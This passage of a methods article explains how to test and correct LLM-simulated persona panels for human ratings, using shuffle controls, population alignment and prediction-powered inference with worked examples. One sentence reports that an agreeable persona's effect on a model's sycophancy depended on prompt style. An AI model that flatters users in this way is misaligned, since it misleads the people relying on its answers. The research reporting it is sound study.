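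To test whether the trait scores improve accuracy, the researcher can shuffle them so that each persona gets another rater's scores. If the prompt contains nothing else about the rater, this requires no new ratings, because the researcher can swap the finished ratings between people. Shuffling leaves the panel's average, ordering and spread unchanged, so any loss of accuracy must come from giving people the wrong profile. The researcher repeats the shuffle, say, 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 shuffles match people as well as the correct scores do, the scores improve accuracy at the usual 5% significance level.

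Ahn and colleagues ran this shuffle 10,000 times on the simulations that had explained 4.4% of the variance, and no shuffle explained more than 0.036%. The personal information clearly helped, but it included demographics, cognitive tests and economic preferences as well as personality. To test the Big Five alone, a researcher would have to shuffle only the five scores, leave the rest of each description unchanged, and run the model again.

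The control has two weaknesses. A panel that exaggerates a trait's effect fivefold can pass, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. A perfect panel can also fail if there are too few raters. If agreeableness correlates .20 with leniency, the leanings of ideal personas based on agreeableness alone would correlate only .20 with people's leanings, so this test also needs about 194 raters.

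**Past ratings.** The model gets the person's ratings of the tuning items instead of their traits. A simpler version without a language model takes the item's average rating and adds how far above or below average this person usually rates. If personas don't predict ratings better than that, there is little reason to use them for people who have already rated something. In Ahn and colleagues' data, people's earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of their stable, question-specific differences from others, while the model captured about 10%.

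### Changing the prompt and the model

The researcher should repeat the simulation with the traits worded differently. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the effect of an agreeable persona on sycophancy depended on the style of the prompt. But *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025), which used profiles of 522 real people, found that turning a structured list of survey answers into a biographical story did not significantly improve predictions of their choices. Repeating the simulation with a second model is just as important. Chen and colleagues calculated how consistently a trait's effect kept the same direction across models, and a rater study could report that figure alongside the range of slopes.

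It is also worth checking that a trait affects only what it should. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) changes a persona's appetite for risk and asks it to choose a sales region and the colour of a phone case. The choice of region should change while the colour stays the same. Testing the colour alone isn't enough, because a model that ignored the persona would pass. For raters, the human data show which criteria a trait affects. If agreeable people rate feedback as kinder but no easier to read, agreeable personas should do the same.

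| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Personas beat no persona, but correct scores do no better than shuffled ones | The extra text helps, perhaps by making the model stricter. There is no evidence that the scores do. |
| Correct scores beat shuffled ones, but the simulated slope is much steeper | The model has the direction right and exaggerates the difference between kinds of people. |
| People's slope is close to zero, with a narrow interval, and the personas' is not | The model is acting out a stereotype. |
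| Slopes match, but the spread is too narrow | The panel can help study that trait, but it will understate how much people disagree. |
| The ordering matches, but individuals don't | The panel can help choose items for a group, but not for a particular person. |
| Past ratings work better than traits | This is the expected result. Traits are then useful mainly for people who have not rated anything. |
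| The slope changes a lot with the wording or the model | The finding applies to one prompt and one model, and needs checking again after any change. |

### Making the panel more like people

If a panel fails, the remedy depends on the cause. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) distinguishes panels that contain the wrong people from panels that contain the right people but simulate their answers wrongly. Selecting or reweighting personas can fix only the first problem. Giving agreeable personas less weight, for example, doesn't stop each of them from rating too generously.

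Population alignment is a way of choosing the right people. Hu and colleagues, who selected 5,000 personas from a pool of sketches of real people, did it in two stages. They first had a model answer a Big Five questionnaire as each persona and calculated a ratio:

ratio = how common these answers are among people / how common they are among the personas

If 10% of people but only 2% of personas give anxious, withdrawn answers, those personas have a ratio of 5. The researchers kept the 70% of personas with the highest ratios. They then paired personas with real respondents so that the total difference in their answers was as small as possible, and made personas whose answers were closer to their pairs' more likely to enter the final set.

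The paper tested the result mostly on questionnaires and surveys, but also on six behavioural games. On a benchmark of social-science experiments, in which personas read the experimental material and then answered questions, the selected set of personas had an accuracy of 0.72, and the best public collection had 0.69. These results don't show that an agreeable persona rates essays as an agreeable person would, because the selection didn't use anyone's ratings.

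Wang and colleagues developed the Personality Structured Interview to improve simulated answers by giving the model more information about each person. It has 32 open questions designed to bring out personality. For example, they ask people to describe a moment when art inspired them, because asking whether they value art tends to get a yes or a no. They put 357 people's answers into prompts and had seven models fill in a 60-item questionnaire as each person. The simulated scores correlated with people's own at .43 to .52 on average, depending on the model. This was about as good as an earlier method based on two-hour life interviews, though the new interview took 34 minutes.

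They measured "behaviour" with another questionnaire, on which people and personas reported how often they helped colleagues or did things that harmed their employer. Among personas, the correlations between traits and these reports mostly had the same direction as among people, except for openness, but were often too strong. Nobody observed anyone at work, so the interview has passed only tests based on self-reports.

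A similar limit applies to *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025), which used a model to write life stories from people's posts on the social network Bluesky. A check found contradictions in 18% of these stories, compared with 63% of stories that a model had invented. In one opinion survey, the personas based on posts matched the public's answers about as closely as the invented personas did, and in another they matched somewhat more closely. *SYNTHIA* did not test ratings.

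Asking people about the kind of thing they will rate is more promising. The model in Ahn and colleagues' study recovered more of people's individual differences on ten questions about government policy (13.4 percentage points of the variance) than on 29 other questions (0.4 points). Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the descriptions lacked relevant information on the other questions or the model failed to use it. But we would probably learn more about a student's ratings by asking about feedback that once helped or annoyed them than by asking about parties and tidiness.

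Fine-tuning on human answers can fix one fault while making others worse, so checking only the spread of answers can be misleading. In one comparison, fine-tuning widened the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the model became worse at telling people apart, and the correlation between its average answers and the human averages fell from .77 to .59.

### Correcting the average with a small human sample

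If the goal is a group's average rating, the simulation doesn't have to be accurate. Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of human ratings to measure the simulation's error, then subtracts that error from a much larger set of simulated ratings:

corrected average = average of all simulated ratings + average of (human rating − simulated rating) in the human sample

Suppose 200 students give a piece of feedback an average rating of 2.20. Their personas give it 2.60, so the simulation is 0.40 too high. The researcher also has personality scores for 10,000 other students from the same schools who have not rated anything. Their personas give the feedback an average of 2.55. The corrected average is 2.55 − 0.40, or 2.15. It is slightly below 2.20 because, according to the model, the 200 students are a little more generous than the rest.

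That adjustment is only worth making if the model can tell generous students from strict ones. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average + λ × (simulated average in the large group − simulated average in the human sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the simulated ratings. When the large group is very large, the best λ is the correlation r between human and simulated ratings, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations (human over simulated). The corrected average is then as precise as an ordinary average of n / (1 − r²) human ratings.

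The student feedback study gives a realistic range for the correlation. Many of Furuhashi and colleagues' models managed about .1 without a student's past ratings, and the best reached .48 with them. This table assumes standard deviations of 0.70 for human ratings and 0.42 for simulated ones:

| Correlation | Best λ | Corrected average | 200 human ratings are worth, with λ = 1 | 200 human ratings are worth, with the best λ |
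|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 0.17 | 2.19 | 161 | 202 |
| .48 | 0.80 | 2.16 | 255 | 260 |

At a correlation of .10, an unlimited number of simulated ratings adds the equivalent of two people, and without the weight it does more harm than good. At .48, it adds the equivalent of about 60. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human ratings needed falls by a proportion of r². A correlation of .48 would let the researcher recruit about 154 students instead of 200.

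The method may not provide even the equivalent of two extra people, because the researcher has to estimate the best weight from the same 200 ratings, and errors in that estimate reduce precision. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that for normally distributed data the method helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is .07 for 200 ratings. The safer version, which estimates the weight on one half of the sample and applies it to the other, needs a correlation above .10.

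The figure of 60 holds only if the 10,000 students in the large group have also rated something before. Even then, the part of the correlation that comes from recognising good feedback doesn't help estimate the average rating of a single piece of feedback.

Gains in real studies have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. In Wei and Zhu (2026), *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, the best language models added about 2.6% to the effective sample size of a health survey and 2.8% to that of an opinion survey. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier waves of the same surveys added 12.2% and 7.5%. Language models have the advantage when no earlier data exist. One language model predicted people's ratings of their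 own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The human sample and the large group come from the same population, or the researcher knows how to weight them so that they match. Invented personas don't qualify unless their profiles have the same distribution as real people's.
- The researcher did not use the 200 ratings to train the model or choose the prompt.
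- The model and prompt are the same for both groups.
- The human ratings are independent, so 200 ratings from ten students count for much less than 200 from different students.

The correction also can't fix bias in the human sample. If only enthusiastic students agreed to take part, the corrected average describes only them. A single correction for everyone may not suit every subgroup. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which such a correction reduced the error for non-Hispanic white people by 45% but increased it for women by 59%.

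The method can also correct a trait effect when it is applied to a regression. Some correction is essential here, because a simulated panel can get the average right and still get the trait effect wrong. Wei and Zhu found that the gains were usually smaller for regression slopes than for averages, so a researcher studying personality will probably need nearly as many human raters as without the simulated panel.

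### Which uses need a valid panel

Using a simulated panel to estimate what a group thinks requires evidence that the panel matches people, or a correction based on human ratings. The evidence needed depends on the claim. Accurate averages are enough for choosing between two styles of feedback, but a claim about how divided opinion is also needs the right spread, and a claim about how personality affects ratings needs the right slope between traits and ratings. Many studies check only the averages, including 35 of the 52 papers using simulated people that Ahn and colleagues reviewed.

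Other uses don't depend on whether a real person would give a particular rating. A teacher might ask twenty personas to find problems in a piece of feedback. If one points out that the feedback uses a term the class hasn't learned, the teacher can check the lesson plan, whether or not a real anxious student would have raised it. A developer might use personas to test rating software, where strange inputs are useful however rarely real raters would enter them. Hullman and colleagues also see a role for simulated participants in finding confusing instructions before a study begins.

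The argument against this is that people rarely treat such results as only suggestions. A teacher who fixes the five most frequent complaints is assuming that the panel's frequencies match those of real students, and one who stops looking when the personas produce no new complaints is assuming that students have no others. Models may miss the problems a fifteen-year-old would notice, such as an explanation too long to finish.

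Screening research ideas with a model is riskier still. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas about personality and ratings are true, and the model "confirms" 81% of the true ones and 83% of the false ones. Those rates are the highest in the comparison with published experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite. The model would confirm about 8 true ideas and 75 false ones, so a confirmed idea would be no more likely to be true than one picked at random. Ideas are also harder to check than a missing definition, because each one needs a new study with people.

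It is therefore reasonable to use a simulated panel to produce varied objections and software tests, as long as someone can easily check each result and nobody counts how many raters agree. To find out whether the panel needs personality traits, a researcher can ask the same model for twenty different objections without any personas, then compare that list with the panel's to see which contains more real problems.
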